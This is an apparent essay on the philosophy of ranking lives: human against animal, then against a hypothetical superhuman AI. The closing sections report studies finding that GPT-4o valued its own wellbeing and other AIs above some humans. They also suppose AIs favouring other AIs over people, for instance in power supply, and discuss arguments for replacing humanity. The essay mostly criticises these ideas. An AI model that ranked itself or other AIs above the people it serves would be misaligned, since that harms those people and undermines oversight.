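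Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn to rank humans far above animals. But a learned view isn't necessarily mistaken, since people also learn that slavery is wrong. Adults may rank humans higher than five-year-olds do because they better understand what a person and those who depend on her lose when she dies. They may also want to feel comfortable about having eaten pigs for years. Comparing children from vegetarian families with children from families that eat meat might help separate these explanations.

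The philosophers Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas argue that people can be more certain that all humans are morally equal, and superior to animals, than they can be of any argument to the contrary. Others reject this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, because they think even firm convictions need scrutiny. The experiments give a reason for caution about human superiority. If people tend to favour their own species whether or not it is worth more, their wide agreement that humans are worth more is weak evidence for that belief.

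## The case against ranking lives at all

If people are biased towards their own species, perhaps they should not rank lives at all. Critics of ranking disagree about how much of it to give up. Peter Singer objects only to giving the same interest different weight in different species, while the most radical critics hold that a chicken's life has the same value as a person's.

### Equal pains, unequal deaths

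Singer's principle of equal consideration is a way to compare interests, not animals. In *Animal Liberation*, he notes that a slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, because a horse has thicker skin. But some blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer argues that if it is wrong to cause the baby that much pain for no good reason, it is equally wrong to cause it to the horse.

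Singer's principle gives equal weight to equal pain, but it does not make all lives equally valuable. Suppose a mountain rescuer with one dose of morphine reaches a woman and a dog with equally painful broken legs. If nothing else differs between them, he has no reason to favor either and could toss a coin. But if the ledge starts to crumble and he can save only one, the principle lets him choose the woman, because she would lose decades with her children and the dog only a few years of walks and company.

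Two interests can have the same name without being equal. The course notes *Peter Singer* give the example of castration, which affects a cat's interest in sex differently from a man's.

The principle also leaves open whether the woman loses more and, if so, how much. In Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo describes two views compatible with it. On the "unequal weight view", an elephant has more at stake in life than an ant, perhaps because it has a more complex brain and lives longer. On the "equal weight view", which resembles Višak's, people can judge each life only by the standards of its own species, so neither animal has more at stake.

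### Regan's lifeboat

Tom Regan thought Singer's approach left animals with too little protection. In an exchange with Singer in The New York Review of Books in April 1985, he argued that utilitarians can condemn slavery only for its consequences, so they would have to accept it if the consequences were good enough. He thought they would have to accept some animal experiments for the same reason. Singer agreed that an experiment could be permissible if it reduced suffering enough, and added that the same was true of experiments on humans.

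In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argued that animals have rights because they have "inherent value", which does not depend on their usefulness or on how pleasant their experiences are. A being has inherent value if it is a "subject of a life", with perceptions, memories, desires, feelings and a welfare of its own. Abbate explains in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that this includes at least every normal mammal over the age of one. In Regan's view, inherent value has no degrees, so all subjects of a life have it equally, and nobody may treat any of them as a mere resource.

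Yet Regan thought that some deaths are greater losses than others. In a case that Futility Closet's *Decision Time* (2011) reprints from his book, four normal adult humans and a dog are on a lifeboat that can hold only four. All five will die unless one goes overboard. Regan held that the dog should go, and that it would not be wrong to throw a million dogs overboard to save the four humans.

Regan based this on his "worse-off principle". When people must harm either a few innocents or many, and each of the few would lose more than any of the many, they should spare the few. On the invented scale used earlier, a woman loses 400 by dying and a dog loses 4. Regan compares losses one individual at a time, so the 4 million that a million dogs would lose between them does not outweigh the woman's 400. He also accepted the reverse, that a million humans could be thrown overboard to save one dog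 if death would harm each human less than it would harm the dog.

Regan can answer critics who see a contradiction between the dog's equal value and its place at the bottom of the list. He can say that equal value entitles everyone to have their losses weighed fairly, even if those losses are unequal. Similarly, a doctor who treats a heart attack before a sprained wrist doesn't think the second patient is worth less.

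*Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) discusses another defence, by Daniel Kary, who argues for saving the human because the experiences a human can have are of greater intrinsic value. If this means adding the value of experiences to the inherent value of whoever has them, it fits badly with what Regan says about numbers, because a million dogs would have a million equal shares of inherent value and the four humans only four.

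Singer's objection is harder to answer. Regan had said that the lifeboat differs from a laboratory because nobody forced the dog to run a risk for others, and all five passengers were in the same danger. Singer imagined a fatal virus that infects both dogs and humans. Scientists can find a cure only by experimenting on some of the victims, who will die. Nobody has forced the dogs into this danger either, so it seems Regan must allow the experiment. Since he refuses to add up losses, he would also have to prefer experimenting on a million dogs to experimenting on one human. Utilitarians would say that, with enough dogs, the harm to the dogs was greater.

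Regan could answer the first part of this by changing his reason. The humans on the lifeboat would be just as safe if the dog had never been aboard, whereas the scientists need the dog's infected body. Only the scientists use the dog as a resource, so Regan can oppose the experiment and still let the dog go overboard. Whether the dog is used as a resource is also a better test than how the danger arose. Singer cites the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who pointed out that nobody would ask whether drowning animals had fallen in or been pushed before rescuing them. But changing the reason doesn't resolve the case of the million dogs on the lifeboat, which Regan would still sacrifice.

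The worse-off principle also ranks human deaths. Regan wrote that a woman in her prime would lose more by dying than her senile mother would. In a 2004 preface, he added that rational beings have access to a higher satisfaction, which comes from thinking impartially about moral choices. Abbate objects that this favours people who reason from abstract principles over people, often women, who find fulfilment in caring for particular others. She acknowledges that researchers dispute how far men and women differ in this. Her other objection, which doesn't depend on that dispute, is that oppressed people often have fewer opportunities for satisfaction, so applying Regan's principle in a lifeboat would favour the privileged. She recommends that he stop comparing the value of lives, but he would then need a different justification for throwing the dog overboard.

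### Korsgaard's question: important to whom?

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the claim that humans matter more than animals makes almost no sense. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that everything important is important to someone, and everything good is good for someone. Humans may matter more to themselves, while a hen's life matters more to the hen. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she also argues that mattering more to God would not by itself make humans more important absolutely.

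Korsgaard calls value "tethered" to the creatures for whom things are good or bad. She does not conclude that value is a matter of opinion, because something could still be good from every point of view. Sebo (2019) explains in *Review of Fellow Creatures* that humans could therefore be superior only if they were more important to everyone, including the other animals. The farmer's dinner would have to matter more than the hen's life even from the hen's point of view. Korsgaard thinks this is plausible only on a picture of the world in which everything strives towards human good.

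Bernard Williams also denied that the universe has a point of view, and concluded that humans may go on favouring humans. Korsgaard accepts that people may be partial to those who matter more to them, but only within limits, and not because those individuals are worth more. She also rejects Mill's ranking of lives. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), a summary of her book, she argues that art and science are not good for animals that cannot appreciate them, so those animals' lives are no worse for lacking them.

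Someone like Kagan could reply that "humans matter more" means only that everyone who can act has a stronger reason to protect humans than to protect other animals. One can state that claim without specifying to whom humans are more important. Korsgaard would answer that such reasons must come from what is good for some creature. Her argument therefore depends on a theory of value that her opponents can reject without contradicting themselves.

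Korsgaard's view is harder to defend when only one life can be saved. If a firefighter can carry either a man or a rabbit out of a burning house, most people would say he should take the man, which seems to imply that the man matters more. Korsgaard answers that creatures have selves to different degrees. Memories, friendships, habits and projects tie a creature's experiences into one continuing life, and a creature with fewer of these ties may lose less of itself by dying. On her view, the firefighter should save the man because death matters more to him, which doesn't imply that the man himself matters more.

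This is close to McMahan's account of ties to a future self, but Korsgaard gives more weight to the ties that animals have. Frequent beatings make a dog fearful or aggressive even if it remembers no particular beating, so its past affects how it experiences the present. She is less sure that weak ties make pain less bad, and she says in a footnote that she is ambivalent about the whole conclusion.

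Korsgaard's answer also requires the firefighter to compare the man's loss with the rabbit's. Yet she says that, if value is tethered, nobody can say which of two outcomes is better when the goods in them go to different creatures. She acknowledges this gap by recommending saving the human only if what is good for someone can somehow be turned into what is good absolutely. She also refuses to add up goods across creatures, so a lifeguard who could save either one swimmer or five could not justify saving the five on the grounds that it would do more good in total.

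Unless she allows comparisons of loss, she gives the firefighter no guidance. Allowing them seems better, though it would make her advice in rescues much like Regan's. She would have to give up little of her view, since she could still deny that human interests deserve a general preference.

### Equal rights and equal lives

The American legal scholar Gary Francione argues that every sentient being has an equal right not to be property. In *Introduction to Animal Rights* (2000), he rejects Singer's view that an animal needs a sense of its own future to have an interest in staying alive. He reasons that sentience helps animals survive, so any sentient being has that interest.

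Francione accepts that people may save a child before a dog in a real emergency, but denies that this justifies using dogs. Someone might also save a young woman before an old man, but nobody infers from this that laboratories may experiment on old men. He adds that most conflicts between humans and animals are not emergencies, because people create them by breeding animals for food and research.

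In *Speciesism* (2004), Joan Dunayer calls writers such as Singer and Regan "new speciesists" because they still rank humans, and the animals most like them, above other animals. She holds that all sentient beings have equally valuable lives and that people should presume insects are sentient.

In *Environmental Egalitarianism and 'Who do you Save?' Dilemmas*, Michael (1997) distinguishes equal treatment from the idea that lives are equally valuable. Francione's case against using animals needs only a kind of equal treatment, whereas Dunayer defends the claim that lives are equally valuable. Korsgaard's argument also counts against Dunayer, because if there is no standpoint from which a woman matters more than a wasp, there is none from which they matter equally.

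### Sebo on uncertainty and very large numbers

People who cannot decide between these views still have to act. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that they should consider beings that might matter, without waiting for proof. He opposes "human exceptionalism", which he describes in *Who Matters* (Norton Learning Blog, 2026) as the idea that humans always matter most and take priority.

He considers two ways to act under this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a crab feels pain when a cook boils it. On a precautionary approach, the cook should act as if the crab feels pain. On an expected-weight approach, the cook should count its possible pain at a tenth of its full weight.

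Even a small weight can add up. Sebo imagines the head of an animal rescue centre who can save either ten elephants or ten million ants. If welfare adds up across individuals, the ants may have more at stake together, even if each elephant has far more at stake than each ant. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion", after Parfit's repugnant conclusion. But refusing to add up welfare seems to imply that a future with ten billion happy people is worse than one with ten very happy people. The book does not choose between these views.

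Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how insects could outweigh humanity if capacities for pleasure and pain are added up. There are about 10^19 insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity, their total would equal that of 10^13 humans, over 1,000 times the number alive. Even if the chance of this were only 10%, the insects' expected total would be more than 100 times humanity's.

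The same reasoning extends to creatures that probably feel nothing. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) discusses nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons each. He cites an estimate of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons on Earth, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. Humans have about 86 billion neurons each, but less than 1% of the total. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept in theory that vast numbers of tiny creatures could take priority. He expects utilitarians not to give them priority in practice, because nobody knows how to improve such creatures' lives, many insects may have lives that are bad overall, and helping anyone in the distant future may depend on human survival.

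Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think Sebo's practical advice is milder than his principles imply. They combine four claims he treats as possible: that insects count morally, that everyone who counts has an equal stake in life, that welfare adds up, and that equal interests count equally across species. Someone who accepted all four would have to steer a runaway trolley into a human stranger to spare two ants.

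All four claims are less likely to be true together than any one is alone, but this does little to protect the stranger if people multiply probabilities by numbers of individuals. If each claim had an independent 20% chance of being true, all four would have a 0.16% chance, and ten million ants would still count for as much as 16,000 humans. To avoid this result, someone has to reject adding up across individuals, as Regan and Korsgaard do, or give very small probabilities less weight than multiplication does. Precaution doesn't solve the problem, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is no reason to assume that the harm will happen, and caution about the ants puts the stranger at risk.

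Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong do not say whether readers should accept the radical conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject one of the claims. Sebo warns that people's intuitions may mislead them because they find it hard to empathise with small animals or imagine large numbers. Because so much depends on whether insects feel anything, the numbers are a strong reason to find out, and to avoid harming insects when that means giving up little. They are a much weaker reason to sacrifice anyone now, since the chances are guesses and the result changes with them.

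### Emergencies and farms

Defenders of ranking can reply that people cannot do without it. A firefighter who refuses to compare lives can only toss a coin to decide whether to save a child or a hamster from a burning house. People also make such choices routinely outside emergencies. A health ministry that sprays against malaria puts children before mosquitoes, and a farmer who protects a grain store puts people's food before the lives of mice. If all sentient beings had equally valuable lives, both practices would be hard to justify, except perhaps as self-defence.

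The firefighter case is a serious objection to Dunayer, and to Korsgaard if she cannot compare losses. It does not work against Singer or Regan, who would tell the firefighter to save whoever has more to lose. A defender of ranking can fairly say that this ranks lives by what they contain, but as Francione argues, giving an animal lower priority in a rescue does not entitle others to use it.

Most of these writers, whether they rank lives or not, would let the firefighter save the human, and they also condemn factory farming. Singer wrote in 1985 that he and Regan fully agreed in opposing the use of animals as food and research tools. Korsgaard concludes that people should not eat animals at all, and Sebo wants to end factory farming partly because that would benefit humans too. Kagan ranks animals below people but can still agree with them, because cheaper meat is a small benefit compared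 with the prolonged suffering of tens of billions of animals, even if each counts for much less than a person.

Korsgaard notes that people who think the present treatment of animals is justified tend not to write about it. Philosophers may therefore agree less than the literature suggests, though this doesn't weaken the comparison between cheap meat and suffering.

The agreement does not extend to farms where animals live well. Singer allowed that painlessly killing a happy hen might not be wrong in itself, but Regan, Francione and Korsgaard reject even humane farming. Carl Cohen wants researchers to use more animals in experiments, while Regan and Korsgaard want them to use none. Singer would permit an experiment in rare circumstances, but thought there were good utilitarian arguments for abolishing animal experimentation immediately, because the suffering is immense and the benefits are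 uncertain.

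## What the rankings imply for an AI above us

The ways of ranking humans and animals can also be applied to machines, including a hypothetical sentient AI that exceeds humans in reason, self-awareness and depth of feeling by as much as humans exceed dogs. Most of the rankings would give little or no weight to an AI that felt nothing, however intelligent it was.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, calls an AI "superhuman" if it resembles humans in every morally relevant way but vastly exceeds them in at least one. He imagines an AI that can feel a trillion times as much pleasure as any person, and another whose friendships and achievements are as far beyond people as cryptocurrency is beyond a sea turtle. He asks whether people should agree that such an AI ought to be saved before them, as they would save a baby before a dog, or insist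 that they are its equals. He leaves the question open, and the rankings lead to different answers.

### The AI's place in each ranking

Anyone who ranks lives by what they contain would normally have to put this AI first. On the invented scale used earlier, a woman of 30 loses 400 by dying and a dog loses 4. An AI with 1,000 years ahead of it, each worth 50 units, and a tie of 0.8 to its future self would lose 40,000. Its death would be a hundred times as bad as hers, the same ratio as between her death and the dog's. If the AI needed few resources, it could also be one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries.

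Software can be copied, however, which could change the result. Suppose that the engineers save a copy of the AI every night and that a restored copy is the same individual. If a fire destroys the machine, the AI loses about a day, which is worth roughly 0.1 on the same scale. A firefighter who ranks lives by their contents should then save the dog.

A higher moral status would add to the AI's advantage. If each unit of its welfare counted five times as much as a person's, its death would count for 200,000, and it would take the deaths of more than 500 women to outweigh it. On a threshold view, the AI and the woman are both persons, so killing one is as wrong as killing the other. A ranking by species puts the woman first, but if it rests only on loyalty to one's own species, it gives the AI no reason to agree.

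Not all critics of ranking would protect humans either. Singer would save whoever had more to lose, which would usually be the AI. Regan's worse-off principle implies sacrificing a million humans to save one AI, since no single human would lose as much as the AI would. Dunayer would count the AI as the equal of a human or a wasp. Korsgaard would ask to whom the AI was supposed to be more important.

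| Ranking | Where the AI stands | Whom to save if there is room for one | Killing a human to benefit the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| By contents | Above humans, if it has more to lose | The AI | Allowed for a large enough gain, unless humans have a right not to be killed |
| By graded status | Above humans | The AI | Allowed for a large enough gain, unless rights forbid it |
| By a threshold | Level with humans | Whoever has more to lose, or toss a coin | Forbidden, except perhaps to prevent a catastrophe |
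| By species | Below humans, at least from a human point of view | The human, if a human is choosing | Forbidden if being human matters in itself; loyalty alone doesn't settle it |
| No ranking | Level with humans, or not comparable | Whoever has more to lose, or toss a coin | Forbidden for Regan and Francione; allowed for Singer if the gain is large enough |

In the table, the AI is superior in every respect. Schwitzgebel also imagines AIs that reason superbly but have no emotions, and a planet-sized machine that feels immense pleasure but cannot think. A utilitarian would rank the pleasure machine far above humanity, while a Kantian might not count it as a person.

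### Whether anything could rank above persons

Of these views, the threshold view gives humans the most protection without favouring their species, because an AI could improve forever and still not outrank them. But this holds only if no moral status is higher than that of persons. Philosophers have mostly debated whether such a "supra-personal" status is possible when discussing drugs, genetic changes and implants that might enhance people, but their arguments also apply to machines.

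The American philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be such a status. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), he holds that everyone with the characteristics that make someone a person has the same status. That status depends on having the capacity to act on reasons and to be accountable to others, not on how well someone does these things. Greater powers would therefore produce "an enhanced person" and not a being of a higher kind. Buchanan's view, like Rawls's range property, gives good and bad reasoners equal status.

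Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that moral status can have thresholds that enormous differences cross but moderate ones don't. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a language school. Some students know much more Spanish than others, but the school treats them alike, and it still has an advanced class. Similarly, all humans might share one status while a superhuman AI had a higher one.

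Buchanan also describes persons as inviolable, and it is hard to see how anyone could be more than inviolable. Agar answers with McMahan's view that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to prevent an accident that would destroy a town, so even persons are not absolutely inviolable. Even if saving 1,000 people could justify killing one person, it might not justify killing a being of higher status.

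Agar finds it harder to explain why nobody can describe what would give a being this higher status. He answers that people could not fully understand the relevant capacity without having it. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. In the same way, someone who really understood a higher kind of moral reasoning would already be capable of it. He accepts that we would also expect to be unable to describe a higher status if there were none.

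He therefore adds an inductive argument. He says there are already three levels: rocks, which have no status, sentient animals, and persons. Since practical reason could improve without limit, he thinks the series is unlikely to end with us. He compares this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where the inference starts from a single inhabited planet, and considers his own argument stronger because it starts from three cases.

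But a rock has no moral standing, so the step from rocks to sheep shows only that some things count morally and others don't. The only remaining example of a higher status above a lower one is persons above animals, and unitarians like Singer deny even that. Agar therefore has at most one example, which is no better as evidence than the single planet.

Agar also thinks people should defer to sincere beings with much greater intellects, as a student accepts a mathematician's word that 0.999… equals 1. But the student can learn the proof, and the mathematician gains nothing from the answer. An AI that claimed that AIs outrank humans would benefit from being believed, and humans could not check its reasoning.

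Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that a higher moral status than ours is possible, but Jesse Gray argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower one.

### A line just below ourselves

Humans drew the line between animals and persons just below themselves. DeGrazia argues that vastly superior beings would have about as much reason to claim a higher status than persons as persons have to claim a higher status than animals. Persons are far more accountable than dogs, but the difference is one of degree. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it not to bite visitors. If persons outrank dogs only because they are far more accountable, then beings who are far more accountable than persons should outrank us.

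A principled threshold would have to depend on an ability that lower beings lack entirely and that changes how others may treat those who have it. The ability to refuse is a good candidate. A woman can understand what a surgeon proposes and say no, and he must then leave her alone. A dog that struggles at the vet's has not refused in this sense. An AI might understand the operation a million times better than the woman does, but its refusal would not be any more of a refusal than hers.

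The AI might reply that her understanding is too poor for her refusal to count. Bostrom and Savulescu (2009), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise a similar argument by the philosopher Daniel Wikler. Societies already restrict how some adults with cognitive impairments can vote or spend their money. Wikler tentatively concludes that if a large population became as superior to ordinary people as ordinary people are to those adults, that population might, in some circumstances, have a duty to make decisions for the rest.

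Whether he is right depends on what competence means. If it means being able to handle one's own affairs, a woman who manages her savings does not become incompetent when her neighbours become geniuses. She might become incompetent if they made finance too complicated for her to follow. Even then, her guardian would have to act for her good, so losing control over her affairs would not make her a resource for anyone else.

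The threshold is therefore principled if it depends on an ability like refusal, but arbitrary if it only marks the point where humans happen to have more reason than other animals. Even a principled threshold would have to protect any ape that can refuse in the relevant sense, and it does not explain why babies are protected.

Humans would prefer a view on which nothing outranks them, but Douglas points out that this preference is not evidence that the view is true. He adds that rejecting levels of moral status would not necessarily help us. An AI with more and stronger interests than ours could be owed more than we are, even if equal interests counted equally.

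### Preferring one's own kind

Some defenders of humanity, including Bernard Williams, do not claim that humans rank highest. Julian Savulescu criticised Williams's defence in a 2009 chapter whose title ends with the question "What Do We Owe the Gods?", where the gods are enhanced beings. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) describes the chapter as a defence of personism, the view that personhood matters morally and species does not. Under personism, a godlike AI that was a person would be owed at least as much as any human person. Whether it was owed more would depend on whether anything ranks above persons. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) defends Williams against Savulescu's criticism.

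Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, gives a more personal version of the defence in "Why I Am Not a Successionist". She agrees that a theory of value on which only biological humans matter would be hard to justify. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers. She would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She could accept very gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, which is how she thinks chimpanzee-like ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

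Panickssery says that biology gave her this preference. One reader replied that biology had also given him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. This is a fair reply if the preference's natural origin is supposed to justify it. She could answer that love of one's family, unlike the wish to hurt opponents, is worth keeping on reflection.

Pugh and his co-authors look for a similar justification. It may be permissible to save one's brother instead of two strangers, but not to save a stranger because he shares one's race. They suggest that partiality is justified only by attachments that are valuable in some way. Even if our attachment to humanity is valuable, they think that partiality towards humanity could only limit enhancement, not rule it out.

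The drawback of Panickssery's answer is that an AI could use it too. She accepts that it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to their own. By the same reasoning, she cannot complain if an AI prefers other AIs. Such loyalty does little harm between families of similar power who live under the same laws, but it would be much more dangerous if AIs ran the power stations. Loyalty would not justify killing anyone, but the AIs could still give all the electricity to other AIs and leave people to freeze.

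Humans have evolved to favour their kin, but engineers could build an AI with no such attachment, or with an attachment to humans. Partiality can therefore explain why people would want AIs that care about humans, but it cannot show that an AI without that attachment to humans would be making a mistake. This is a reason for developers to be careful about how they build AIs.

### Rank and permission to replace

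Rank can settle whom to save when not everyone can be saved, but it does not by itself permit anyone to remove the lower-ranked. Suppose a pilot with one seat left in her helicopter finds a girl of ten and a man of 90 on a flooded roof. She may take the girl and leave the man, because the girl has more to lose. If another helicopter then rescues him, nobody may drown him so that the girl can have his flat. The pilot leaves him to a danger the flood created, whereas someone who drowned him would be creating the danger for the girl's benefit.

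The same is true of an AI that outranks humans. It might deserve the last seat, but an argument for replacing humanity would need further premises. One is that humans and AIs cannot live side by side, which is doubtful if people could keep even a ten-thousandth of the resources of a very rich future. Another is that a gain to AIs can justify killing humans or preventing them from having children. People who believe in a right not to be killed can reject the claim about killing, even if they think the AI's life is worth more.

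Supporters of the total view cannot draw the distinction so sharply because, on their view, killing someone and failing to save someone differ only in their effects. The distinction therefore protects people only if some moral limits do not depend on total wellbeing.

It also matters who creates the shortage. If AIs and people competed for land and energy, they would do so because developers had built the AIs. Francione similarly says that people create most conflicts with animals by breeding them. A captain who sells more tickets than he has lifeboat seats is still to blame for the deaths, even if he saves the passengers with the most to lose.

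Rescuers may not know whether an AI counts morally. Schwitzgebel imagines a fire with five humans in one room and six robots in another, where nobody knows if the robots are persons. If robots had full rights, rescuers would have to save the robots. If each robot instead counted for 15% of a person because it had a 15% chance of being one, the six would count for 0.9 and the humans would come first, but 34 robots would outweigh the five humans. Schwitzgebel is dissatisfied with this compromise because it would make robots that are persons second-class citizens, and could still let people die to save robots that are not. He and the philosopher Mara Garza suggest not creating AIs whose claim to human-level moral consideration is unclear, but he thinks governments and companies are unlikely to coordinate on such a policy.

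### Whether our treatment of animals sets a precedent

People rank themselves above animals and also kill tens of billions of them a year, so in practice they treat a higher rank as permission. Agar thinks this shows what beings above us could rightly do to humans. He assumes that such beings would treat people exactly as people deserved, without abusing their power, and argues that this could still be terrible.

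At present, nobody may kill a person in a medical experiment, however much other people would benefit. Agar suggests this may be because persons are capable of practical reason, or because no being has a higher status than they do. Only the first reason would still hold if a superior being arrived. He favours the second, because people accept sacrificing organisms of lower status for those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys for human patients. Superior beings might therefore be entitled to use humans in their own medical research.

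He does not expect humans to get much in return. Monkeys have died in research on Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey with Parkinson's ahead of a human patient. He concludes that it would be wrong to create beings of higher status. Nobody has a duty to create them, and if they never exist, they will have no needs that override those of humans.

Veterinary research counts against Agar's explanation. Many people who accept the monkey experiments would also accept killing some laboratory cats to test a vaccine for other cats, although the cats that benefit have no higher status than the cats that die. This suggests people think it is permissible to use cats because of what cats are like, whether or not a superior being benefits. If that is right, persons would not lose their protection when a superior being arrived.

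Agar also treats the way people commonly treat animals as a guide to what is permissible, though philosophers on both sides of the debate about ranking condemn much of it. Douglas notes that this conflicts with Agar's own assumption that superior beings would never mistreat people. Given that assumption, the right comparison is with a world where people never mistreated animals. In that world, the existence of humans might not make animals worse off, especially if people had to compensate them for any harm.

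Douglas adds that a harm can be outweighed even if its victims are not compensated. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich lives, and it is not clear that creating them would be wrong. The same reasoning could support creating superior AIs, but it is a weaker argument for replacing humans with them, because the observer adds persons without removing the animals. The animals would still have had good reason to object, if they could.

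The precedent argument can also be made as a prediction. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes a principle called "recurprocity", which holds that beings can hope for roughly the same treatment from their superiors that they give their inferiors. An artificial superintelligence might therefore be kind to humans because it hoped for kindness from its own successors. Van Belle rates his confidence in this principle as "high" but says that the rating is subjective and that no empirical evidence supports the list of principles it belongs to. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans.

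The hope that its own successors will treat it kindly gives an AI only a weak motive to treat humans kindly. Reciprocity works because the person who receives a favour can return it, but humans could not influence how a later AI treated the present one. A successor might copy the present AI's example, but people have not generally treated animals as animals treat one another.

A farmer who defends his treatment of animals by saying that higher beings may use lower ones as they like cannot consistently object if a higher being uses him. He can avoid the inconsistency by giving up that defence, and either way his view would not give an AI permission to harm his neighbours. If his treatment of hens is wrong, an AI that treated people the same way would also be doing wrong.

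### How current models weigh lives

AI models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human attitudes to rank. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. From the choices they estimated how much value each model placed on each outcome. To compare quantities, such as numbers of lives, they fitted a curve:

U = a × ln(N) + b

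Here U is the value the model seems to place on N lives or years of healthy life, and a and b are estimated separately for each group. Setting two groups' values equal gives an exchange rate between them. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

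The logarithm can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. If a is 0.2 for two groups, a difference of 0.46 in b makes one life in one group worth ten in the other. Forcing a model to choose may also create a preference that it would not otherwise express. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in wording and format could change models' apparent values. When GPT-4o could give a neutral answer, it mostly stopped ranking nationalities. In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium repeated the exchange-rate method on newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* and again found unequal values in most of them. But that test compared groups of people, so it does not show how the newer models rank humans against AIs.

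In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' attitudes to animals with a 1,003-item benchmark, psychological questionnaires and writing tasks. The models reliably recognised speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. They expressed slightly less speciesism than people on the questionnaires, but were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. In the writing tasks, they often justified harm to farmed animals but refused to justify harm to other animals.

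The models showed no preference between a human and an animal described as having equal mental capacities, and they tended to save the animal when it was described as more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models were responding to capacity rather than species. By contrast, most participants in the "Humans First" experiments favoured humans even over animals with superior minds.

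These results are already dated. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced it with several newer generations. The models in the speciesism study and in Arctotherium's test date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may answer differently, and answers to hypothetical choices don't show what an AI would do if it controlled a hospital or a power grid. But the speciesism study is still worth repeating with AIs in place of animals, because a model that ranks lives by capacity might rank a superhuman AI above the people it works for.
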